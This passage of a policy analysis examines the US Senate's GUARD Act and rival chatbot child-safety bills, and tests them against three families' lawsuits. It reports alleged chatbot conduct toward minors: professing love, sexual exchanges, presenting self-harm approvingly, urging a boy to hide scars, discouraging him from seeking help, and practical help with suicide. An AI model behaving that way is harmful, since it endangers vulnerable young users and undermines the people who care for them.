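The parents' experience supports the second objection. Furniss had used parental controls and screen-time limits, and the Raines thought their son was using ChatGPT for homework. All three boys were teenagers, so the April version of the CHATBOT Act would not have required their families to have an account. But a parent who set one up could have read conversations like those the Raines found only after Adam's death.

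The letter was part of a longer campaign. Blumenthal told the committee that dozens of parents had held a vigil outside the Capitol the week before. National Parents Union's *NPU Applauds Bipartisan Senate Committee Vote Advancing GUARD Act* (2026) describes parents carrying photographs of their dead children into Senate offices for two years. The group also cites a letter from 33 state attorneys general urging Congress to pass the bill quickly.

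### The markup

Matthew and Maria Raine, Garcia and Furniss attended the committee's meeting on 30 April. Hawley told the committee what had happened to families in the audience, according to Medill News Service. Blumenthal named Matthew Raine, Garcia and Furniss. He said the legislation had "directly resulted" from bipartisan work that included their hearing, according to a transcript in the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*. Britt thanked the parents and told them, "Your stories are what has motivated the movement."

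Other senators gave additional reasons. John Cornyn of Texas hoped the bill would bring the families some comfort. He also said it built on his state's work and praised State Senator Angela Paxton, according to his office's *Cornyn Backs AI Guardrails to Prevent Child Abuse* (2026). Coons compared AI to social media, saying that AI was developing even faster and that Congress had "even less time" to control it, according to Duball's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. Democrats Amy Klobuchar, Cory Booker and Sheldon Whitehouse argued for repealing Section 230, the liability shield for online services.

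That morning, the committee also adopted Hawley's managers' amendment, a package of changes from a bill's leading supporters. The public saw the text only afterward. Roll Call reported that the amendment limited the age-verification requirements to companion chatbots. It also softened a criminal provision that would have covered any chatbot that merely posed a risk of sexual conversations with minors, and dropped a requirement that chatbots remind users every 30 minutes that they are not human. Medill News Service still described the bill as requiring age checks for all chatbots.

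Two of the senators who voted yes wanted further changes. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, said he had "questions and concerns" about the privacy and security of age checks. Cruz objected to keeping children away from chatbots that could benefit them, and pointed to the Alpha School in Texas, which teaches with AI. Members therefore agreed on the text less than the unanimous vote suggests. By voting yes in committee, senators with doubts could keep the bill moving, with time left to amend it, and avoid opposing it in front of the parents.

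Hawley told Fox News that the bill had overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". Fox News does not report which companies took part or what they asked for. Before the markup, NetChoice, a technology trade group, publicly urged the committee to reject the bill. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, also publicly opposed it. Blumenthal warned his colleagues that companies would keep working against it "behind the scenes with armies of lawyers and lobbyists".

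A private campaign, if there was one, won no votes but may have influenced the amendment. AI companies would welcome the narrower age checks and narrower crime, but those changes could also have come from senators worried about privacy or a First Amendment challenge. In their published statements, the sponsors do not explain who asked for the changes. Hawley described the result as "very modest" and said he had at times thought the sponsors should have gone further.

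### Whether the testimony drove the vote

The senators' thanks are weak evidence by themselves that the testimony had an effect. Politicians have reason to thank bereaved parents in the audience whether or not their testimony made a difference, and crediting the families also helped the sponsors promote the bill. Hawley's letter of 18 September is better evidence because he wrote it before the bill existed and used the testimony to justify extending a formal inquiry from one company to five.

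The order of events also suggests that the parents influenced the bill. Before the hearing, Hawley's inquiry concerned Meta and focused on romantic and sexual conversations. Six weeks after the hearing, he introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. By then, three of the witnesses' families were already at the centre of the public debate. By the time the bill left committee, it also covered chatbots that solicit suicide or self-harm. Meta's leaked rules help to explain the provisions on sexual content, but the parents' cases better explain those on suicide.

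However, the senators could have learned about those cases without a hearing. Garcia's complaint had been public for almost 11 months and Furniss's for nine, and both contained much more of the chats than a witness could read aloud in five minutes. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the testimony from that of the lawsuits. The hearing probably added attention, sworn accounts that senators could cite, and personal contact with the families.

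Hawley traced the bill to a conversation with Britt. At the markup he recalled that she had come to him after "a hearing on this subject" and asked why Congress could never do anything to protect children. He did not give the date, but it was probably the September hearing, since Britt questioned the parents there. If so, the testimony directly helped start the bill. But her question also expressed a frustration with earlier failures that no single hearing could have caused.

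Congress had been working on children's online safety for years. In 2024 the Senate voted 91–3 for the Kids Online Safety Act, which mainly concerns social media. The Judiciary Committee unanimously approved Hawley and Durbin's STOP CSAM Act, aimed at child sexual abuse material, in June 2025, three months before the parents testified. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Questions Witnesses During Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Protecting Kids Online* reports that the full Senate twice passed a bill on sexually explicit deepfakes, in July 2024 and January 2026. In February 2026, committee chairman Chuck Grassley described a package of child safety bills as part of the committee's "longstanding" bipartisan work (*Grassley Opens Judiciary Committee Executive Business Meeting on Bipartisan Child Safety Package*, 2026).

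The GUARD Act was the only item that every committee member supported that day. Members split 12–10 along party lines on three nominations and 18–4 on a carjacking bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. But the STOP CSAM Act had also received unanimous support, without these witnesses, so the subject of child safety may explain the 22–0 vote better than the parents' testimony does.

Hawley and Blumenthal had also been working together on AI legislation since 2023, before Sewell Setzer died. Hawley then chose the witnesses for a hearing meant to expose harm to children. His existing interest in the subject therefore gave the parents a national platform, where their testimony strengthened his case for a bill.

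The parents' presence at the markup did not decide the outcome either. Mitchell reported the day before that the bill was expected to have enough votes. Only seven senators had attended the September hearing, so at least 15 of the 22 who voted had missed it. They could have watched a recording, read the record or met the parents privately, and Blumenthal urged colleagues to talk to the families. But nobody has published evidence that any senator who opposed the bill changed sides after hearing them.

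The testimony most likely helped determine when Hawley introduced the bill and what it covered, and had less effect on the vote margin. Some kind of chatbot bill would probably have followed the Meta revelations anyway. Grassley sent the GUARD Act to the Senate without a committee report, according to Congress Docket's *S. 3062 GUARD Act*, an unofficial record of the bill's progress. A report might have made the testimony's influence clearer, since committee reports usually explain why members think a bill is necessary.

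### From the committee to December 2026

Hawley called on John Thune, the Senate majority leader, to schedule an immediate floor vote and threatened to force one if he did not. Grassley formally reported the bill on 11 May, and it went onto the Senate's calendar as number 406, which made it available for debate but did not set a date. Mitchell had reported another possible route, a broader AI bill from Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee that included the GUARD Act. Blackburn hoped her bill would get President Trump's national AI framework through Congress.

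The House version has made less progress. Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced it on the day of the markup. Congress Docket's *H.R. 8623 GUARD Act* shows that the House sent it to the Judiciary Committee and the Energy and Commerce Committee, and lists no later action. Foushee was already worried that it would stall. Earlier children's bills had passed the Senate and then lost bipartisan support in the House after members amended them.

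The House instead passed its own package, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, by 267–117 on 29 June. The package combines 12 bills and would require parental controls for AI chatbots and many other services. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports that Blackburn, Blumenthal and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposed it. They preferred the Kids Online Safety Act, which would give platforms a "duty of care", a legal obligation to act to prevent certain harms. Two leading supporters of the GUARD Act thus opposed a House bill that included some protections for chatbot users.

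On 5 August the Commerce Committee approved the Kids Online Safety Act and the CHATBOT Act by voice vote. *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* (Liu, 2026) reports that bereaved parents attended again, some holding pictures of their children. The CHATBOT Act had become stricter since April. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, Cruz said teenagers would now need a parent's consent to open an account, and their accounts would start with the most protective settings. Companies would have to refer suicidal minors to crisis services and, if the family had a linked account, tell their parents.

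Garcia's lawyers had asked for almost the same kind of alert in her written answers to senators, so the parents' arguments may have improved the bill they had seemed to criticize. However, OpenAI had also introduced alerts for linked accounts by then. Cruz's description still does not include the GUARD Act's ban on AI companions for minors.

The committee also approved Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, which would bar chatbot advertising to minors and limit how long companies keep and use what a chatbot remembers about them. Cruz wanted to let parents choose a longer period, because memory can help with tasks such as learning a language. Cantwell thought unlimited memory was too risky for children. The families' lawyers had similarly asked companies not to store information about a user's mental health.

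By then, several bills covered the same ground. Adam Schiff of California, who had questioned Raine at the hearing and voted for the GUARD Act, also sponsored the CHATBOT Act. In June he and John Curtis of Utah had introduced a third bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). Senators can support several bills in committee, but someone has to reconcile them before one can become law.

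In September, the debate about AI shifted to other dangers. After groups of AI agents hacked into public websites, Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on another of their bills, which would create a federal programme for assessing AI systems. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the November election.

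On 16 November, Hawley and Durbin introduced a bill to stop companies from using arbitration agreements signed in advance to keep cases about online harm to minors out of court. Furniss, one of the parents, had asked for this 14 months earlier. The hearing that followed on 17 November, however, was about the gaming platform Roblox. Myriam Gilles, a law professor at Northwestern University, told senators that a right to sue that ends in secret arbitration "is a right in name only".

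By then, a proposed amendment to the annual defence bill (NDAA) included another Hawley–Durbin bill, which would make it easier for victims of child sexual abuse to sue online platforms. Supporters of other measures often try to attach them to the defence bill because Congress passes one every year. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) does not mention the GUARD Act among the measures in that amendment.

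The table lists the main federal bills discussed here that would affect children's use of chatbots or their families' ability to sue.

| Bill | Main approach | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Ban AI companions for minors | On the Senate calendar since 11 May 2026 |
| CHATBOT Act (Cruz, Schatz) | Family accounts and parental consent | Commerce Committee approval, 5 August 2026 |
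| Youth AI Privacy Act (Markey) | Limit advertising and chatbot memory for minors | Commerce Committee approval, 5 August 2026 |
| SAFE KIDS Act (Curtis, Schiff) | Safety, privacy and parental-control rules for chatbot providers | Announced 23 June 2026 |
| KIDS Act (House) | Parental controls for chatbots, within a wider online safety package | Passed by the House, 29 June 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act (Durbin, Hawley) | Let victims sue AI companies | Introduced in the Senate |
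| Arbitration bill (Hawley, Durbin) | Keep advance arbitration agreements from blocking minors' cases | Introduced 16 November 2026 |

As of 5 December 2026, there is no public sign that either chamber has held a floor vote on the GUARD Act. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it and seek a new committee vote.

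## Whether the GUARD Act would have reached these cases

The GUARD Act now on the Senate calendar differs in important ways from the bill Hawley introduced. The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) prints both versions, with the October 2025 text struck through and the committee's replacement after it. Neither version would apply to past conversations, because the bill would take effect 180 days after becoming law. Testing it against the three families' cases therefore requires assuming that the committee's version was already in force when the boys began chatting and that their parents' allegations are true.

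### What the committee approved

The main provision bans AI companions for anyone under 18. The bill defines an AI companion as a chatbot that simulates "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction" by showing lasting affection for users, by engaging with their emotional disclosures, or by keeping up a persona and presenting itself as a sentient being, a fictional character or a "social entity".

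A company offering a companion would have to make every user open an account and prove they are an adult. It would have to freeze existing accounts on the day the law took effect, until their owners passed the check. Typing in a birth date would not be enough. The company could accept government identification, rely on a check already done by a bank, app store or phone operating system, or use another "commercially reasonable" method. It would have to repeat the check periodically, but not "every time" someone talks to a companion, as The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports.

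Other rules cover nearly all chatbots, including ChatGPT. A chatbot would have to say at the start of each conversation that it is not human, and it could not claim to be human or a licensed professional. It would also have to tell users regularly that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services.

The bill creates two crimes, which also apply to nearly all chatbots. One covers chatbots that engage minors in sexually explicit content. The other covers chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to commit suicide, injure themselves, kill someone or carry out other imminent violence. For either crime, prosecutors would have to prove that the company offered the chatbot "knowing or with reckless disregard for the fact" that it did these things. In criminal law, recklessness usually means being aware of a serious risk and taking it anyway without a good reason, so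 carelessness is not enough.

| Provision | Introduced, October 2025 | Approved by the committee, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a chatbot an AI companion | What its makers designed it to do | How it behaves |
| Age checks | All chatbots | AI companions only |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start |
| Sexual content crime | Chatbot poses a risk of soliciting minors | Chatbot engages minors in explicit content or shows it to them |
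| Self-harm and violence crime | Chatbot encourages, promotes or coerces, whatever the user's age | Chatbot solicits, induces or coerces minors |
| Who can commit the crimes | Anyone who designs, develops or offers the chatbot | Anyone who makes it publicly available |
| Maximum fine or civil penalty | $100,000 | $250,000 |

The Record and some other reports give the old figure of $100,000. Neither crime carries a prison term, so federal law would class both as infractions, its lowest grade of offence. The total fine could still be large if courts counted a separate offence for each child harmed. But the crime is making the chatbot available, so courts might count only one offence however many children it harmed. A single fine would mean little to Google, whose 2024 deal with Character Technologies was worth more than 10,000 times the maximum.

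### Sewell Setzer

Character.AI would clearly count as an AI companion because its Daenerys character met both parts of the definition: it kept up a fictional persona and professed love for Sewell. Character Technologies would have had to refuse him access in April 2023, when he was 14, and a false birth date would not have changed that. The cash card he later used for his subscription would not have given him access either, unless the bank's records wrongly listed him as an adult.

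Shared devices are a weak point in the bill. Sewell opened one account on his mother's computer and later tried to get access through her Kindle. The bill lets a company rely on age information from an operating system or app store account, which on those devices might have been his mother's. It bars companies from treating a user as an adult just because he shares an internet address or device identifier with one, but that rule may not stop a child from using an account that a parent has left open. The ban would have made it much harder for Sewell to start, but he might still have gained access.

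The rule against posing as a licensed professional would have protected him less. It would clearly have covered the "licensed CBT therapist" character in Garcia's complaint, but her lawyers took the screenshots of that character after his death. He did use mental-health characters, and the bill also prohibits indirect claims to be licensed, which might cover a character that only acts like a therapist. But he was most attached to Daenerys, who posed as a queen and a lover.

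The required notices might not have changed much either. Character.AI already told users that everything its characters said was made up, and Sewell still wrote in his journal as though Daenerys had feelings. The bill also does not define when a new conversation begins. If a teenager returns to the same chat for months, a company could argue that one notice at the top is enough. The original 30-minute reminders would have avoided that problem.

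Garcia's main complaint about the last months of her son's life was that the chatbot did not tell him to talk to a person and that the service had no way to alert an adult. The bill requires neither, and it has no rule on how a chatbot must respond when a child mentions suicide, apart from the criminal ban on encouraging the child to attempt it. If Sewell had got past the age check, his conversations might have been no safer.

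### Mandi Furniss's son

The companion ban would have applied to J.F. too. He signed up at 15 with a false name and a disguised email address, neither of which would have passed the bill's age check. If he had got in anyway, the bill's two crimes would have mattered.

The sexual content crime fits the alleged chats best. Federal law limits "sexually explicit conduct" to intercourse and certain other acts, so a kiss or a declaration of love would not count. But Furniss described explicit exchanges, some mimicking incest, and Hawley said at the hearing that Furniss's son had resisted and the chatbot had kept trying. If the full logs confirm these accounts, the content would probably be explicit enough.

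Proving what the company knew would be harder. Character Technologies could not easily deny that minors used an app rated for ages 12 and up. Its filters suggest that it knew characters could write sexual messages but was trying to stop them. Prosecutors would need internal records, such as user complaints from 2023, to show that it knew the filters were failing. By late 2024 Garcia's lawsuit had put the company on notice, so ignorance would have been a much weaker defence. The crime would therefore be easier to prove against a company that ignored warnings than in the first cases of harm.

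The self-harm crime is less certain to apply, because the committee narrowed it. Under the October wording, a character that presented self-harm as a loving secret would very likely have "encouraged" or "promoted" it. Under the new wording, the character must have solicited, induced or coerced J.F. to harm himself. "Solicited" is a poor fit, because the character described its own behaviour and did not tell him to copy it. "Induced" is more plausible, because Furniss testified that J.F.'s injuries began at the time of that exchange.

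Prosecutors would face another problem with those words. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court read "encourages or induces" in an immigration law to cover only intentionally soliciting or facilitating a crime. A defendant would certainly point out that a chatbot has no intentions in the legal sense. But requiring the chatbot to have intent would make the GUARD Act's crime almost useless, so a court would more likely look at what the chatbot wrote and what the company knew.

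The committee also added homicide to this crime, but the message about children who kill their parents was not a request to commit one. The character claimed only to understand such killings "a little". A chatbot that advised a child to hide his scars from his parents would not be committing a crime either. A prosecutor could use that advice as evidence of inducement, but the bill has no separate rule against discouraging a child from seeking help, which chatbots allegedly did to both J.F. and Adam Raine.

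### Adam Raine

Adam's case is the hardest because OpenAI offers ChatGPT for many purposes and he first used it for homework. Under the October definition, the company could have argued that it had not designed ChatGPT to simulate friendship. That argument is weaker under the committee's definition, which describes a chatbot that simulates emotional interaction and engages with a user's "emotional disclosures". By the end, Adam was telling ChatGPT about his suicide attempts and it was calling itself his friend, which fits that description almost exactly.

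But the definition applies to a chatbot, not to a single conversation, and the bill does not specify how often a chatbot must behave this way. Courts could read it broadly and treat ChatGPT as a companion because it becomes one for some users. OpenAI would then have to check everyone's age and shut out minors, including those who only wanted help with geometry. Or courts could decide that a general-purpose chatbot is not a companion even if some users confide in it. The committee deliberately limited the age checks to companions, which supports the narrower reading. Under that reading, Adam could have kept using ChatGPT.

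Alternatively, OpenAI could train ChatGPT to help minors with schoolwork without acting like a friend, and keep the more personal version for verified adults. That would address much of what the Raines say was wrong with GPT-4o's design. The risk of a $250,000 penalty might persuade the company to do this before a court settles the definition. This could be the bill's most useful effect for a teenager in Adam's position, but nothing in the text guarantees it.

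If ChatGPT is not a companion, the self-harm crime would still apply to it, but the bill's wording would again make prosecution difficult. The family's strongest evidence is that ChatGPT gave Adam practical help on the night he died. Unlike California's criminal law, however, the bill does not mention aiding or assisting a suicide. Prosecutors would have to argue that ChatGPT induced his death, using the replies in which it told him he did not owe his parents survival and asked him not to leave a sign that might have led someone to stop him. OpenAI would point to ChatGPT's referrals to help and Adam's long history of suicidal thoughts. The October wording would have made prosecution much easier, since offering to write a suicide note can reasonably be called encouragement.

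They would also have to show what OpenAI knew before April 2025. The company publicly admitted in August, after Adam's death, that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. Earlier internal test results could show that it already knew. Adam's flagged messages would help only if the company had received the flags at the time.

The bill's notices would probably have made little difference. ChatGPT had already suggested many times that Adam seek help, and a general reminder to consult a professional is weaker than a referral to a crisis line.

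### What the parents asked for and what the bill provides

| Request | Who made it | In the committee's version? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep under-18s off chatbots | Garcia | Partly: AI companions only |
| Test products for safety before release | Furniss, Garcia | No |
| Require independent certification | Furniss | No |
| Make companies publish their research | Garcia | No |
| Keep the right to sue in court, without forced arbitration | Furniss | No |
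| Build in limits on self-harm conversations for users of all ages | Raine | No: the crime covers minors only |
| Let states regulate AI | Garcia, Raine | Yes, if state rules are at least as protective |

The parents' last request was that Congress not stop states from regulating AI. When Amy Klobuchar asked whether anyone thought it should, Garcia said she did not, and Raine said the technology was too dangerous and had moved too fast for that, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record.

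The bill's main provision is closer to what another witness, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, wanted. When Katie Britt asked everyone for one change, Torney answered, "Robust age assurance and no AI companions for minors." Mitch Prinstein, the psychologist, asked for frequent reminders that AI is not human and a ban on chatbots calling themselves therapists. The committee kept most of the ban but weakened the reminders when it dropped the 30-minute notices.

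The bill does not provide for safety testing, and the Justice Department could not easily add it later. The committee let the attorney general write regulations but barred any that would impose a requirement the bill does not expressly authorize. It also removed a clause giving the attorney general power to subpoena documents and testimony in civil investigations. Such subpoenas might have forced companies to disclose some of the research Garcia wanted them to release.

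Families could not sue under the bill. The US attorney general could seek penalties and restitution, while state attorneys general could only ask a court to order a company to comply. Parents could still sue under state law, and the bill might strengthen their claims. In many states, a violation could help them prove negligence, the approach Garcia tried with a Florida statute. A company that let a 14-year-old use an AI companion without an age check would have a weak defense. But this would not help a family whose contract requires arbitration, because the bill does not limit arbitration.

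The bill also would not give parents access to a dead child's chats. Klobuchar asked Garcia whether parents were entitled to know that a child was using a chatbot, or that the conversations pointed to danger, and Garcia said yes. The bill would not give parents that right while the child is alive either. The Raines read Adam's conversations because they got into his phone, but Garcia was still fighting a trade-secret claim over her son's last words 19 months after he died. A short clause requiring companies to give parents a dead child's chats could have prevented that dispute, although it would need to protect other people mentioned in the chats and teenagers who had reason to fear their families.

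### Age checks and free speech

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, argues that the amended bill still burdens adults' speech and privacy. The age checks it names depend on a person's real identity, and EFF points out that millions of Americans lack current identification or an account at a major bank. Others may give up a service rather than identify themselves. That concern is understandable for companion chatbots, since people tell them things they would not want linked to their names.

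The bill would require companies to collect as little data as possible, encrypt it when they send it, delete it when they no longer need it and never sell it. A check through a phone's operating system could confirm that someone is an adult without giving the chatbot company a copy of their driving licence. These measures would reduce the risk but not remove it, because some company would still have to hold the identity record.

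*Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* helps the bill's supporters on the constitutional question. In that June 2025 case, the Supreme Court upheld, 6–3, a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check visitors' ages. The majority reasoned that states can keep minors away from material that is obscene for them, and that an age check is an ordinary way to do it. It considered the burden on adults incidental and applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to serve an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. The three dissenters wanted strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means that would work.

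*Paxton* strongly supports age checks for sexually explicit chatbots. It offers much less support for a ban on all AI companions, because most of what companions write is not obscene, even for a 14-year-old. Minors also have free-speech rights. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court applied strict scrutiny to a California ban on selling violent video games to minors and struck it down. The state's studies showed at best a correlation between the games and aggression. If courts treated AI companions the same way, the lack of research showing that they cause harm would become a serious legal problem. The bill describes protecting children from companions as "a compelling governmental interest", but that would not bind a judge.

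The ban's defenders could reply that a chatbot's output is not speech at all, a question Judge Anne Conway left open in Garcia's case. Prinstein made a related argument to senators, saying that the problem was the programming that keeps children engaged and makes them believe a chatbot is human, and that "It's not the content." This argument works well for a rule against chatbots claiming to be human. It is less convincing for the companion ban, because a chatbot can fall under the ban for writing affectionate messages or playing a fictional character, and both are hard to separate from content.

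Richard Blumenthal, the bill's co-author, told the hearing that a chatbot is "a service offered for profit", not free expression. That is a weak answer, since companies also sell newspapers and video games for profit. At the markup, according to his office, he warned colleagues that lobbyists would raise the First Amendment, but he did not explain why they would be wrong. The committee seems to have expected a challenge, because it added a clause that would keep the rest of the law in force if a court struck down one part. The criminal offenses and notice requirements could survive even if the companion ban were struck down.

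### Useful tools and vague definitions

Civil liberties groups warned that the bill could stop children from using chatbots for homework or customer service, as The Record reported when the committee voted. The amendment addresses much of this criticism, as EFF acknowledges. A chatbot that explains algebra without simulating a relationship does not count as a companion, and the bill exempts some narrow-purpose tools.

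EFF still worries about customer service chatbots that recognize frustration and respond with sympathy. An apology for a late parcel hardly simulates a relationship, but it might count as a brief "emotional interaction", which the definition also covers. The exemption may not cover these chatbots, because it applies only to tools that cannot discuss topics outside their purpose, and a shop's chatbot that runs on a general language model may be able to discuss almost anything.

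This uncertainty matters more because each violation could cost a company $250,000. EFF expects companies, especially small developers, to block young people or remove conversational features rather than take that risk. A small developer may find it cheaper to turn teenagers away than to pay lawyers to work out what the bill covers, which a large company can afford to do.

Adam's case is the best argument for a broad definition. If Congress exempted every general-purpose chatbot, companies could offer the same emotional attachment under that label. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, reports that technology companies are trying to shape state rules to exempt some of their main products. Congress could reduce the uncertainty without a blanket exemption, for example by covering any chatbot that repeatedly professes affection for users or presents itself as their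 friend. That wording would cover the replies Adam received but not the parcel service's sympathetic chatbot.

### Isolated teenagers

EFF also argues that a companion could help an isolated teenager practise talking to people or enjoy harmless role play, and that a parent on military deployment might set up an AI storyteller for a young child. It says such families would face "significant hurdles", but the bill is stricter than that because it has no exception for parental consent. The child could use the storyteller only if a parent let them use an adult's account, and the company might have to prevent that too.

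Torney would reply, as he told Klobuchar, that emotional support is not a safe use of AI for anyone. The strongest version of his argument is that isolated teenagers are the most likely to need a chatbot to recognize a crisis, and that companion chatbots have done badly at this in tests. A lonely boy may benefit from 50 pleasant conversations and then get a disastrous reply in the next one. Under the ban, he could still use a general-purpose chatbot to practise asking someone to lunch. But nobody has measured how many teenagers benefit from companion chatbots, so Congress cannot know how much support the ban would take away.

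The bill would also remove that support suddenly. It requires companies to freeze every companion account on the day it takes effect, but not to warn teenagers, phase out their access or refer them to someone else. Nina's suicide attempt after her mother blocked Character.AI suggests that a sudden cutoff is dangerous even if the ban is right. Without weakening the ban, Congress could require companies to warn teenagers and parents and offer crisis support during the 180 days before it takes effect.

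### Parental controls and targeted safeguards

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Ambrose (2026) opposes both age checks for all users and a ban for all minors. She instead wants parents to be able to mark a device as a child's when they set it up. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for this "child flag" and block the user if they found it. Adults would not have to prove their age.

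The main difference is that Ambrose's system lets people in by default unless they have a flag, while the GUARD Act keeps them out until they prove their age. Her approach protects adults' privacy better, but it depends on parents knowing they need to act. A flag on Sewell's phone would not have covered his mother's Kindle or work computer. A flag would have helped J.F. only if the law had classed Character.AI as age-restricted, since the company had rated the app suitable for 12-year-olds. The Raines might not have restricted what they thought was a study tool.

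Ambrose also favours time limits, privacy settings and content filters that parents can easily understand. Furniss had already used parental controls. In written answers published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, she objected that society expects parents "to know about every new app their kids might be using", while the companies learn from tracking those same children. This is the best reply to any plan that relies mainly on parents. Parental controls can still be useful, because an alert to the Raines about Adam's first suicide attempt could have reached them almost three weeks before he died.

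Critics of the GUARD Act also disagree about what should replace it. Ambrose calls the rival CHATBOT Act flawed but says it is right to emphasize parents' role. EFF opposes that bill too. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) calls it a "one-size-fits-all mandate" for how teenagers use AI. EFF prefers privacy laws and enforcement against companies that behave badly. The two crimes the GUARD Act would create are a form of targeted enforcement, but they would usually apply only after a child had been exposed to harm.

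One of Ambrose's proposals, to address children's conversations about suicidal thoughts directly, would fill a serious gap in the GUARD Act. Such a rule could require any chatbot, whether or not it counts as a companion, to stop role play, connect a child in danger to a crisis service and refuse practical help with suicide. It would apply to Adam's conversations without a court having to decide whether ChatGPT was a companion. Congress could add the rule to the bill and still keep the companion ban.
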